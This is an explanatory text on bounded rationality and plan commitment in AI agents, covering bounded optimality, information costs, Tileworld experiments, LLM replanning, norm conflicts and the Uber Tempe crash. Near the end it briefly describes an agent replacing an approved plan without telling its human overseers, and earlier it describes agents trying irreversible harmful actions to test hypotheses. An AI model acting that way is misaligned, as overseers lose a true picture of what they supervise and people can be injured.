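A slightly faster chip may change which program is strictly bounded-optimal. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem when comparing algorithms by ignoring fixed differences in speed and looking at how running time grows with problem size. Russell and Subramanian adapt this approach by calling a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for some fixed number *k*, it does at least as well on a machine *k* times faster as any other program does on the original machine. The comparison uses the worst case among environments at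 each level of complexity, and it has to hold at every level above some threshold.

This standard is easier to meet, and it still rules out programs that fall further behind as problems grow. But the definition puts no limit on *k*. A program that needs a machine a billion times faster could qualify, so the result matters in practice only if *k* is small.

One important problem, for which *k* is about 4, arises when the designer knows how good each action is but not how time will affect the reward. For example, there may be a deadline at an unknown moment, or the reward may fall steadily at an unknown rate. Russell and Subramanian construct a universal program that handles all of these cases by running a series of programs, each designed for a fixed deadline twice as long as the one before.

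The 4 comes from doubling the length of each run. Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds finish 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds after the start. If an interruption comes just before the 15-second mark, the agent has only the answer from the 4-second run, whereas a designer who knew the deadline could have used a run of almost 15 seconds, which is almost 3.75 times as long. The ratio approaches 4 as the runs get longer, so a machine four times faster makes up the difference.

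No other schedule can guarantee a ratio smaller than 4, provided the interruption doesn't come arbitrarily early (*Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, 2025). *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) credits the proof to Zilberstein and colleagues. An agent with a forecast of the interruption may do better. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (2025) examines schedules that use such forecasts and adjust as new ones arrive.

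In the three-rule example, the best choice is no rule for a deadline of 1 second, the first rule for 2 or 4 seconds, and the third rule for 8 seconds. On a machine four times faster, the universal program has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 0 to 10 seconds, the program scores 0.55, more than twice the best score on the original machine. Most of that improvement comes from the faster hardware, because running the third rule alone on the fast machine would score 0.58. The universal program is useful when the designer can't tell which rule will suit the time limit.

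The universal program also needs a way to determine when to stop. If a warning comes before the deadline, the program can stop then. If the value of an answer instead falls steadily with delay, there is no warning, so the designer has to supply a target quality, like the aspiration level in Simon's theory of satisficing. With a loss of 0.05 per second, the right target would be 0.7, the quality of the third rule. To set this target, the designer must already know how good an answer the best program for that rate of loss would give.

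### What the designer has to know

Bounded optimality takes the designer's utility function as given, but a small change in that function can change which program is best. Suppose that having no answer at the deadline scores −1 instead of 0, because the default action does some damage. In the three-rule example with the random deadline, the second rule alone then scores −0.25, because it leaves the agent without an answer half the time. Running the first rule before it scores 0.05, because the agent is without an answer only 20% of the time. A designer who forgot to count the damage would give the two programs equal scores.

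The designer must also know how likely the agent is to meet each environment. If the designer expects a deadline at 6 seconds and installs the second rule, the agent will have no result when a deadline comes at 4 seconds. Russell and Subramanian show that their method does tolerate small errors in the rules and in the estimates of their quality. If each rule is within 0.02 of the best rule with the same run time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program is within 0.04 of the best one. A learning algorithm can achieve this accuracy with high probability given enough examples, but only if the examples come from the same environments the agent will later face.

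One way to avoid choosing a distribution is to include every environment that a computer could simulate. AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, does this by giving each environment a weight of 2^(−*n*), where *n* is the length in bits of the program describing it, so each extra bit halves the weight. But AIXI ignores the computation needed to make its choices. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that an environment with a short description may still take a lot of computation to predict. The designer of a real machine therefore can't work out which program to install from a universal distribution alone.

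Even with the right utility function and distribution, the designer may not be able to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve outside the simple agents they studied. In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) reach a similar view and report that Shlomo Zilberstein considers metareasoning more promising.

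In the mail-sorting example, learning could take place before the designer installed the program. An agent that keeps learning while it works may not have room in its memory for a program that suits every situation it will meet. Russell and Subramanian suggest that it would then have to plan for a shorter period and rewrite itself as its program became obsolete. Their theorems don't cover such an agent.

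### Charging for information

A second theory penalises an agent for changing its behaviour through deliberation. Before it deliberates, the agent has some probability of choosing each action, which may reflect habit or earlier training. Deliberation shifts these probabilities towards better actions, and the penalty grows with the size of the shift. The theory does not require a description of the machine or its programs.

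Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive the charge from three assumptions. The cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the probability of the result, the costs of successive steps add up, and a less probable result costs more. Only a logarithm satisfies all three. Singling out one of eight equally likely options, for example, costs three times as much as singling out one of two. The agent then chooses its final probabilities, *p*(*x*), to maximise

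expected utility − (1/β) × sum over all *x* of *p*(*x*) × log(*p*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*))

where *p*₀(*x*) is the prior chance of action *x*. The number β measures the agent's resources, and a larger β makes information cheaper. The solution is that the chance of an action is proportional to its prior chance times e^(β × utility).

For example, an agent may have two options, worth 1 and 0, with equal prior probabilities. It chooses the better option 73% of the time when β = 1 and 99% of the time when β = 5. As β falls to zero, its choices become random, and as β grows without limit, it becomes perfectly rational. When β = 1, always choosing the better option scores 0.31 after subtracting the information penalty, whereas choosing it 73% of the time scores 0.62.

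The prior matters most when resources are scarce. If the better option has a prior chance of only 10%, the agent chooses it 23% of the time with β = 1 and 94% of the time with β = 5. The formula explains why an agent short of resources relies on its habits, and why it makes small mistakes more often than large ones. Under the formula, any action with a positive prior chance still has some chance of being chosen, however bad it is, as long as β and the loss are finite.

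*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a simple procedure that produces exactly these probabilities. The agent draws options at random from the prior, one at a time, and accepts or rejects each. It always accepts an option with the highest possible utility, and it accepts any other with a probability that falls exponentially with the gap between that option's utility and the maximum. The agent stops at the first option it accepts, so this is a random form of satisficing.

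Suppose 1 option in 1,000 is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. With β = 5, the agent needs an average of 129 draws but finds a good option only 13% of the time. With β = 10, it needs an average of 957 draws and succeeds 96% of the time. These figures would be the same for a million options if 1,000 of them were good, because they depend on the proportion of good options, not their number. The agent can also examine many options in parallel, which makes the method attractive for very large searches.

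Information-theoretic bounded rationality can avoid the regress of reasoning about reasoning. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) describes an agent that never considers the resources its own thinking uses. It tries to maximise utility until its resources run out, and to an observer its behaviour looks like a deliberate compromise between utility and resource use. This means the formula describes an agent that has already stopped, and gives the agent no rule for when to stop.

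More seriously, information is a poor measure of computing time. Choosing the larger of 2 and 3 and betting correctly on a remote digit of π both mean settling on one of two options. If the prior chances are equal, the theory applies the same penalty to a correct choice in both cases, although the first takes an instant and the second may be impossible. A designer could use a smaller β for the harder problem, but would need another theory to determine how much smaller. Ortega and colleagues accept that nobody knows exactly how the information in their theory relates to the time and memory a computer uses.

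In a sharper example from cryptography, a good pseudorandom generator turns a short secret seed into a long sequence that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from a random one without the seed. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use such cases in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* to argue that the standard measure of information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For that observer, the sequence contains no more information than the generator and its seed, even though it looks random to a real machine. Finzi and colleagues propose measures that depend on the observer's computing limits, but use them to assess training data rather than to choose actions.

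Information costs can still fit inside a broader theory of bounded optimality. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) treats them as one special case and mentions applications in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, and in experiments on human behaviour. Information costs are useful mainly because they explain gradual and random errors. A bounded-optimal program may also make errors, but the definition of bounded optimality alone doesn't predict which ones.

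### Betting on unfinished calculations

A third theory concerns agents that don't know the results of calculations they haven't finished. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a version of Savage's bet on a remote digit of π. The agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.6 and a bet that pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit, 0 or 1. Calculating the digit is probably impossible in practice, so it seems sensible to treat it like a coin toss and take the 0.6.

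Bounded optimality does not clearly support this answer. A program that accepts the bet and a program that takes the 0.6 are both short and fast. If the digit is 1, the program that accepts the bet is better, even though nobody can know this. Under this theory, the designer makes the decision instead of the agent, but the designer is just as uncertain about π. The information-cost theory doesn't help either, because its sampling procedure assumes that the agent can quickly evaluate each option it draws.

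*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that estimates made with limited computing can't be expected to obey the laws of probability. Those laws require an agent to give equal probabilities to logically equivalent statements, and discovering that two statements are equivalent can itself take a long calculation. This is a problem for the natural response of giving the digit a probability of one half and calculating as usual.

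Oesterheld and colleagues instead ask how an agent should learn from a long series of decisions. At each step, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which is a small program that recommends an option and promises a certain reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
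- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a new remote digit of π and a certain reward that varies each round. One hypothesis recommends the certain reward and promises exactly that amount. That promise always holds, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and its estimate must eventually be at least as high as the certain reward. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than one half. If the digits are unpredictable, that promise holds on average, so the agent's estimate must also reach one half. The first condition requires the agent to earn what it estimates, which it can do only by taking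 the digit when the certain reward is below one half and the certain reward when it is above.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can meet both conditions by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its budget. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 from the digits of π loses an average of 0.4 each time it wins, so it soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance so that it can eventually bid again, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it judges.

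The theory also covers environments that contain predictions of the agent. For example, one option might give a reward of 0.5, while another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option it would choose, and would therefore choose the other, which is a contradiction. The inductive agent learns from experience that choosing the second option gives no reward, and it settles on the first.

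These guarantees hold only in the limit of infinitely many decisions. They don't show how well the agent will do in its first thousand rounds, or how long it will take to recover from a change in the environment. The rewards also don't depend on how long the agent takes to decide, so the theory doesn't specify when to stop computing and act. Bounded optimality can specify this for a machine with known rules and a known distribution of deadlines.

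The requirement to keep testing hypotheses is also dangerous when mistakes are irreversible. A hypothesis might predict a high reward for an action that would destroy the agent or injure someone, and the agent could find out that the prediction was wrong only by taking the action. Oesterheld and colleagues define success by the reward for the current decision, regardless of its effects on later ones, so their conditions give the agent no reason to avoid such a test.

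## How firmly should an agent keep to its plan as the world changes?

An agent should usually keep to its plan, and reconsider only when a quick check suggests that changing the plan would be worth the time spent thinking about it. Russell and Subramanian's theorems concern agents that start each decision afresh, but many tasks take several steps, and the world may change between them. An agent that reconsiders after every change has little time left to act, but if it never reconsiders, it may carry on with a plan that no longer makes sense. An agent's commitment is how firmly it keeps to its current plan instead of reconsidering it.

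### How plans save thinking

Plans are useful partly because they reduce what an agent has to think about. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, designed an agent around this idea. In one of their examples, a woman who has decided to attend a meeting can ignore options that would make her miss it. She still has to work out how to get there, but she can assume in her other planning that she will be there.

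Their design is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which keeps separate records of its beliefs, its desires and its intentions, meaning what it has committed itself to doing. A plan is a structure of intentions, and it can leave details open. For example, an agent may decide to buy a book before it decides which route to take to the shop or how to pay. This saves the agent from working out details that later events might make useless.

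The agent gets new options from a means-end reasoner, which looks for ways to complete existing plans, and an opportunity analyser, which proposes options in response to changes in the world. A compatibility filter then discards any option that conflicts with the current plan, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. For example, if the agent plans to pay cash for a book, the filter discards the option of spending all its cash at lunch, but keeps that option if the agent hasn't yet decided how to pay for the book.

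A filter override works alongside the filter and sets conditions under which the agent considers an option that conflicts with its plan. If an option meets one of these conditions, the agent suspends the relevant part of its plan and compares that part with the option. It may still keep the plan.

The filter saves time only if it needs much less computation than deliberation. It could check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, which fast algorithms can do. Bratman and colleagues accept that a fast filter may be "leaky" and let through options that conflict with the agent's plan, or "clogged" and block options that are compatible with it.

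The override can't be perfect either. If it triggered deliberation exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could skip deliberating and adopt the new option whenever the override went off.

### One decision, step by step

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the design with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has several jobs to do, and the first is to fix a terminal with a faulty display. Picture tubes often burn out, so Rosie plans to replace the tube and takes a new one along.

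Rosie arrives and finds that the only problem is the contrast setting. The opportunity analyser proposes turning up the contrast, but the compatibility filter discards this option because it conflicts with the intention to fix the display by replacing the tube. However, turning up the contrast is far cheaper than a new tube, and this triggers the override. Rosie deliberates, drops the old intention and turns up the contrast, which saves more than enough money to justify the time spent deliberating.

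Bratman and colleagues then vary what Rosie finds:

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Result | Was that the better policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is too low | Yes | It switches to a much cheaper repair | Yes |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | It switches to a slightly better repair, but deliberating cost more than it gained | No |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | It deliberates and keeps its plan | No |
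| There is a spare tube, worse than the one it brought | No | It keeps its plan, as it would have done after deliberating | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare tube, and comparing them is easy | No | It misses a worthwhile improvement | No |
| There is a slightly better spare tube, but comparing them would delay important work | No | It uses the worse tube and saves valuable time | Yes |

Bratman and colleagues call the agent cautious when it reconsiders in such cases and bold when it doesn't. No setting of the override avoids all three bad results, because making it more sensitive wastes more time on deliberation and making it less sensitive misses more improvements. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one. If the choice is between two similar tubes, it should probably use the one it brought.

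In the last case, Rosie knowingly ignores an option that it would have preferred had it deliberated. In *Planning and the stability of intention* (1992), Bratman argues that failing to reconsider can be rational if the habit behind it serves the agent well overall. This invites the charge of "rule-worship", the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's term for following a rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good. Bratman therefore limits his argument to alternatives that the agent hasn't examined. Once the agent has examined an alternative and found it better, a good habit doesn't justify rejecting it.

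### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld, a simulated grid for testing how agents cope with change. The agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes, while objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter controls.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler version in 1991, in which the agent only had to walk to a hole. Bold agents finished each plan before making another, cautious agents replanned after every step, and other agents replanned after a fixed number of steps. Kinny and Georgeff varied how long planning took and how fast the world changed.

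Bold agents did better when planning was slow, because cautious agents spent so much of their time planning. When planning was quick and the world changed fast, cautious agents did as well or better. Kinny and Georgeff also tried a bold agent that replanned if its target hole vanished, and it beat the more cautious agents throughout their reported comparison. An ordinary bold agent may keep walking towards a hole that no longer exists. Checking for this takes almost no computation, because the agent monitors only one fact.

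Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, ran similar tests on a grid 20 squares wide, with 25 trials of 15,000 time steps for each setting. They varied the speed of the world on a scale from 1 to 80. When planning took no time, bold agents did better up to a speed of about 28, and cautious agents did better above that. Since planning couldn't have slowed the cautious agent, its lower scores in slow worlds may have come from changing direction too often. When planning took four time steps, the delay hurt the cautious agent most, because it made a new plan after every move.

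### Why commitment helps most at a middling speed

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated Kinny and Georgeff's comparison, using a filter with an override instead of a fixed replanning schedule. It used a richer Tileworld, which gave the agent more to deliberate about. The agent now needed fuel, and it could carry several tiles at once but used more fuel when it did. It also scored more if the tiles' shapes matched the holes.

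Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 speeds, with 51 trials of each combination, or 7,854 trials. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, and the agent took one tick to move one square. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed stopped to assess every change it perceived.

More committed agents generally scored higher, though beyond a certain point extra commitment made no difference. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one on average at every speed. The gap was widest at intermediate speeds and statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest. The *t* statistic, which compares the gap with the random variation between trials, rose from 1.1 at speed 1 to 7.0 at speed 20, then fell to 0.7 at speed 60.

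Pollack explains the peak by two opposing effects of speed. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent usually has time to consider them, so filtering saves little. As the world speeds up, the agent has more options to consider and less time for each, so the filter saves more. But ignoring a good opportunity also does more harm, because an agent in a fast world completes only a small share of its possible tasks and each success matters more. Eventually this harm grows faster than the savings from thinking less, and the advantage of commitment shrinks.

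Part of the decline may have a simpler cause. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything, so their results had little room to differ.

Caution was never the best strategy in Pollack's experiment, but it sometimes was in Kinny and Georgeff's. Deliberation was more complicated in Pollack's richer Tileworld, and that favours commitment. The override may also have helped by letting committed agents respond to the most important changes. Pollack's experiment didn't vary these two factors separately, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

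### Rules for reconsidering

In these experiments, the designer chose the level of commitment in advance. Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to adjust it as conditions changed. Their BDI agent observes the world, updates its beliefs and then decides whether to reconsider. If it reconsiders, it reviews its options and intentions and makes a new plan if the old one no longer fits. Otherwise it carries out the next step of the existing plan. The agent decides whether to reconsider by treating deliberation as one more action and estimating its value, as in Russell and Wefald's theory of the value of computation.

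In Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge used a simple, rough estimate of how far away a new hole might be. The agent divides its average distance from all the squares on the grid by the number of holes likely to have appeared since it last deliberated. If its current target is closer than the result, the agent keeps going, and otherwise it deliberates. For example, if the average distance is 12 squares and two new holes have probably appeared, the estimate is 6 squares, so the agent continues towards a target 4 squares away but deliberates if the target is 9 squares away.

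When planning took no time, this adaptive agent beat both the bold and the cautious agents at every speed. When planning took four time steps, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It became less committed as the world sped up and as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain the second trend by saying that more can change during a longer planning period. But their Tileworld rule doesn't subtract planning time, so the trend doesn't show that slow planners should reconsider more often.

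The agent also relied on being told how often holes appear, and this rate stayed the same throughout a trial. A real agent would have to learn the rate and notice when it changed.

In *Intention reconsideration in artificial agents*, Cariani (2024) looks for a rule that would work outside Tileworld. Pollack and Ringuette's original override compared points, and reopened deliberation if a new hole was worth sufficiently more than the current target. This rule fails if the agent wants something other than the highest score. Suppose it needs 100 points as soon as possible, has 95, and is walking to a distant hole worth 10. A 5-point hole opening beside it would get it to 100 sooner, but would not trigger the override because it is worth fewer points.

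Comparing how desirable the options are overall would avoid this mistake. But deliberation already does this, so the override would save almost nothing. Schut and Wooldridge's rule is quick, but Cariani objects that it leaves out relevant facts, such as how many points each hole is worth. This did no harm in Schut and Wooldridge's experiments because every hole was worth 10 points, but it would matter if the values varied.

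Cariani's solution is to compare options one factor at a time, using only factors that the agent already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. A conflicting option reopens deliberation if, on at least one such factor *d*,

*d*(new option) − *d*(current intention) > *τ*

where *τ* is the threshold for that factor. If the threshold for points is 2 and the agent is heading for a 4-point hole, a new 7-point hole triggers the override and a 5-point hole does not. Distance can have its own threshold, so the 5-point hole might still trigger the override by being much closer.

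The rule is general and takes little computation, but Cariani had not yet compared it with the alternatives in simulations. It also fails in predictable ways. It may miss an option that is slightly better on every factor, even if that option is clearly better overall, because no single factor reaches its threshold. It will also trigger pointless deliberation about an option that is excellent on one factor and terrible on the rest.

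Some recent evidence suggests that a selective trigger can match frequent replanning. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that works with a partner and replans when the partner's behaviour contradicts its expectations. In one setting, it replanned twice per episode and scored 1,533. An agent that replanned every ten steps scored 1,490 with 43 replans per episode, and one that used a separate language model to decide when to replan scored 1,480 with 119. Other triggers scored higher in some settings, but none did so consistently.

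### Repairing a plan or starting again

An agent can reconsider its plan without replacing all of it. A traveller whose flight is cancelled can book another flight and keep the hotel, plan a different trip, or stay at home. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) compared three methods of revising disrupted travel plans. The two that repaired the existing plan made fewer changes than the one that replanned from scratch, but no method was best on every measure.

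*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) proposes that an agent's response to a failed action should depend on how far the damage spreads. In Tewari's model, the agent should repair its plan if the damage is below some threshold. Above it, the agent should replan, or abandon the goal if even a new plan wouldn't be worthwhile. When an action fails, the agent has to recheck that action and everything that depends on it. In a plan of ten actions that each depend on the one before, a failure at a random point leaves an average of 5.5 actions to check. The average is 3 if the plan consists of two separate chains of five, and 1 if no action depends on another.

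The threshold also depends on who else relies on the plan. Suppose a new plan is worth 4 points more than a repaired one, before subtracting 2 points for the computing a new plan takes or 1 point for the computing a repair takes. Replanning is then better by 3 points. But if the repair changes two actions, the new plan changes eight, and each change leaves other people 1 point worse off, repairing is better by 3 points. Tewari concludes that if replanning used no resources, an agent would have no reason to keep its old plan unless other people or agents were relying on it.

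That conclusion assumes replanning finds the best available plan, but language models often fail to find it. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in a graph-search task and in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They varied how often the model planned, from every step to never, and it did best at intermediate frequencies in both. In the graph-search task, the agent that planned at every step also backtracked the most. Both environments paused while the model planned, so delay can't explain why planning at every step did worse. An agent with an unreliable planner therefore has another reason to keep its plan, since switching between inconsistent plans may send it back and forth.

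Even when told to plan only if necessary, the models often planned all the time or not at all. Training worked better. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to choose when to plan, and slightly outscored the untrained 70-billion-parameter model in Crafter while generating 85% fewer tokens.

An intermediate frequency isn't always best. In *PilotRL* (2025), another 8-billion-parameter model did best when it updated its plan at every step, and its success rate fell by 14.96% when it updated only every five steps. But it was also trained with updates at every step, which may have put the other schedules at a disadvantage.

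An agent that makes a long plan also commits to the assumptions behind it. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that guessed at unseen parts of their environment and planned all the way to the goal with agents that planned only from what they had observed. Their success rates were similar. In a navigation task, the guessing agents needed about 40% fewer model calls when they had statistics about the layout, but they usually made more failed attempts. The other agents did not have these statistics, which may explain part of the reduction in calls.

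Some of the guessing agents treated these statistics almost as facts, even though a typical one gave only an 83% chance that a particular room lay west of another. All the statistics were accurate, and agents could simply try again after a failed move in the simulation. Huang, Cao and colleagues recommend short plans based on observed facts when the stakes are high and the environment is unfamiliar. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) similarly suggests that a robot may need to check its surroundings sooner when its next action is irreversible.

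### Warnings that conflict with the plan

A filter that discards warnings along with distractions can make an agent dangerous. Stopping work because of a warning usually conflicts with the current plan, so the compatibility filter will reject that option unless the warning triggers the override.

Cariani's rule gives each factor its own threshold, so a designer could set a high threshold for extra points and a very low one for reduced risk to people. However, the rule compares a new option only with an existing intention about the same question, such as which hole to fill next. If the plan doesn't address whether to call for help, the option of calling stays filtered out. The designer would have to make every plan include a decision about whether to continue or stop.

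The trigger must also take little computation. A warehouse robot can detect a smoke alarm almost instantly. But if it is about to store two chemicals that are dangerous only in combination, it may have to look up both and work out how they react to discover the danger. Under Cariani's rule, factors the agent doesn't already know never trigger the override. This is sensible for ordinary opportunities, since an agent that investigated every possibility would get little done, but the robot could miss a serious hazard. The designer could replace this long calculation with a quick lookup by listing dangerous pairs in advance, but the list would protect people only from hazards the designer foresaw.

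Bratman and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an agent might adjust its own override, raising the thresholds after too much fruitless deliberation and lowering them after too many missed opportunities. For safety warnings, this could be a mistake. Suppose one warning in 100 is genuine, investigating a warning costs $1, and ignoring a genuine one costs $1,000. Investigating all 100 costs $100 and prevents a loss of $1,000, so the agent should investigate every time. But 99 of those investigations will end with the agent returning to its plan, and if it counts them as fruitless, it will learn to ignore the warnings. A designer can prevent this by fixing the thresholds for safety warnings or by making the agent consider the severity of a missed warning as well as the number of false alarms.

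Even a well-designed override only starts a new round of deliberation, which may take too long. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a controller that decides whether to call a language-model planner when a plan goes off course, an action fails or a safety signal arrives. As a task continues, the planner must read a growing record of observations, failures and messages, so replanning becomes slower and its timing less predictable. For urgent warnings, the override should therefore trigger a response the designer has already prepared, such as slowing down or moving away from people, and let the agent revise its plan afterwards.

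The revised plan may also need fresh approval from human overseers, which Tewari lists among the burdens of changing a plan. If an agent replaces an approved plan without telling them, they may believe they are still supervising the plan they approved.

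## Why is it hard to resolve conflicts quickly?

An agent often can't resolve a conflict quickly because it has to compare many combinations of options, wait for better evidence or predict how others will react. Filtering out options that clash with the current plan saves time, but it doesn't help when two urgent instructions arrive together or when the plan is based on a misreading of the situation. Designers can rank an agent's goals and rules in advance, or even work out its decisions, but both methods are reliable only in situations the designers foresaw.

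### Where the time goes in four kinds of conflict

Goals conflict when doing better at one means doing worse at another. For example, a courier may have to choose between arriving sooner and driving more safely. The courier has to predict how each route would affect both goals and decide how much extra risk a saved minute is worth. If the courier settles that trade-off in advance, they only have to make the predictions on the road.

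Rules conflict when an agent can't obey all of them at once. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) distinguishes three forms. In a direct conflict, one rule requires exactly what another forbids. In an indirect conflict, obeying one rule means breaking a more general one, as when an ambulance driver has to reach a patient in a park closed to vehicles. In an intersecting conflict, the rules clash only where they overlap. For example, a clerk who must answer customers' questions and must not reveal medical information faces a conflict only when a question is about someone's health. An agent can spot a direct conflict by comparing the rules, but it may discover the others only by working out what each rule means in the current situation.

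Interpretations conflict when the same observations fit more than one account of what is happening. A dark shape on the road could be a plastic bag or a dog. Another second of observation may show which it is, but the driver may need that second to brake. A driver who would brake for either one should brake at once.

Conflicts between agents are harder to resolve quickly when each reacts to the other. Two people who meet in a corridor may both step to the same side, then both step back. Neither can work out the right move by thinking harder, because it depends on a choice the other hasn't made yet. They need a signal or a convention such as keeping to the right, and signals take time to send and understand.

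### Why rules are hard to reconcile

An agent that can't obey all its rules might look for the largest subset it can obey together. The obvious method is to try every subset. With 20 rules there are 1,048,576 subsets, and an agent that checked a thousand per second would need about 17 minutes. With 40 rules, it would need about 35 years.

Cleverer methods exist, but no known method is fast in every case. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) considers a version in which each rule has a value and the aim is to find the compatible set with the highest total. This problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for every case would also yield efficient methods for thousands of other problems that have none so far. The proof starts from a puzzle about dots connected by lines, where the aim is to choose as many dots as possible without choosing two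 that share a line. Any such puzzle can be turned into a problem about rules by treating each dot as a rule and each line as a conflict, so the rule problem is at least as hard as the puzzle.

Many real cases are much easier than the worst one, though an agent with a deadline has no guarantee that its case will be easy. Suppose the 20 rules fall into five groups of four, and rules in different groups never conflict. The agent can then solve each group separately, which takes 5 × 16 = 80 checks instead of about a million. General-purpose solvers exploit this kind of structure and can rule out many subsets at once. The 2017 work translates its problem into a form that commercial solvers accept, and *An Argumentative Approach for Explaining Preemption in Soft-Constraint Based Norms* (2024) does something similar with Partial MAX-SAT, a standard problem in which some conditions must hold and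 as many of the rest as possible should be satisfied.

Checking rules in pairs can also miss conflicts. If three errands take half an hour each and the agent has an hour, it can do any two of them but not all three.

The search grows again if the agent can change rules as well as drop them, as in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025). For example, a shop assistant who must be at the till from 10 to 11 and must also unload a delivery could unload it after 11. This is better than ignoring either duty, but an agent that can keep, change or drop each of 20 rules has about 3.5 billion combinations to consider.

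Uncertainty about the future makes conflicts even harder to resolve quickly. The method in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) assigns a penalty for breaking each rule and looks for the course of action with the lowest expected penalty. The time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of rules, so it quickly becomes impractical. One proposed remedy is to guess which rules are likely to matter and ignore the rest, which would save a lot of computation but could leave out the most important rule.

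### Priorities, weighing and switching

A fixed order of priority avoids nearly all of this search. The agent goes down the list and keeps each rule that is compatible with those already kept, so 20 rules take 20 checks. But under a strict ranking, the slightest breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. A hospital robot might rank keeping corridors clear above delivering on time, which is usually sensible. If it is carrying a defibrillator to a patient whose heart has stopped, it should block the corridor for ten seconds, but the ranking forbids this unless the designer anticipated the case.

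A robot that weighs harms could compare a brief obstruction with a delay that may kill the patient. It can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for, provided its predictions and the weight it gives each harm are roughly right. However, it has to predict how every option would affect everything it takes into account, and this may take longer than the ten seconds at stake.

Switching between options can be worse than choosing either of them. An aircraft that climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute changes altitude by 500 feet in 20 seconds, but one that climbs for ten seconds and then descends for ten at the same rate ends up at its original altitude. If another aircraft is approaching at that altitude, climbing or descending for the full 20 seconds avoids it, while switching causes a collision. An agent should still switch when new information shows that its first choice was wrong,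 but each switch undoes progress, with less time left to recover it.

### Tempe: the cost of changing interpretations

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to a timeline that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published from the car's data, the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

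| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
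| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore kept treating a woman who had been walking steadily across the road as something that had just appeared. It also wasn't designed to consider that people might cross away from a crosswalk. Deciding whether to brake required predicting where the object was going, and a record of its positions could have shown this even while its identity was in doubt. Uber later changed the software to keep that record.

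The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, looked for another path, and gave the human operator a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator at the start of that second. By the end, it could no longer prevent the crash, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It was not set up to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a collision. The car hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph.

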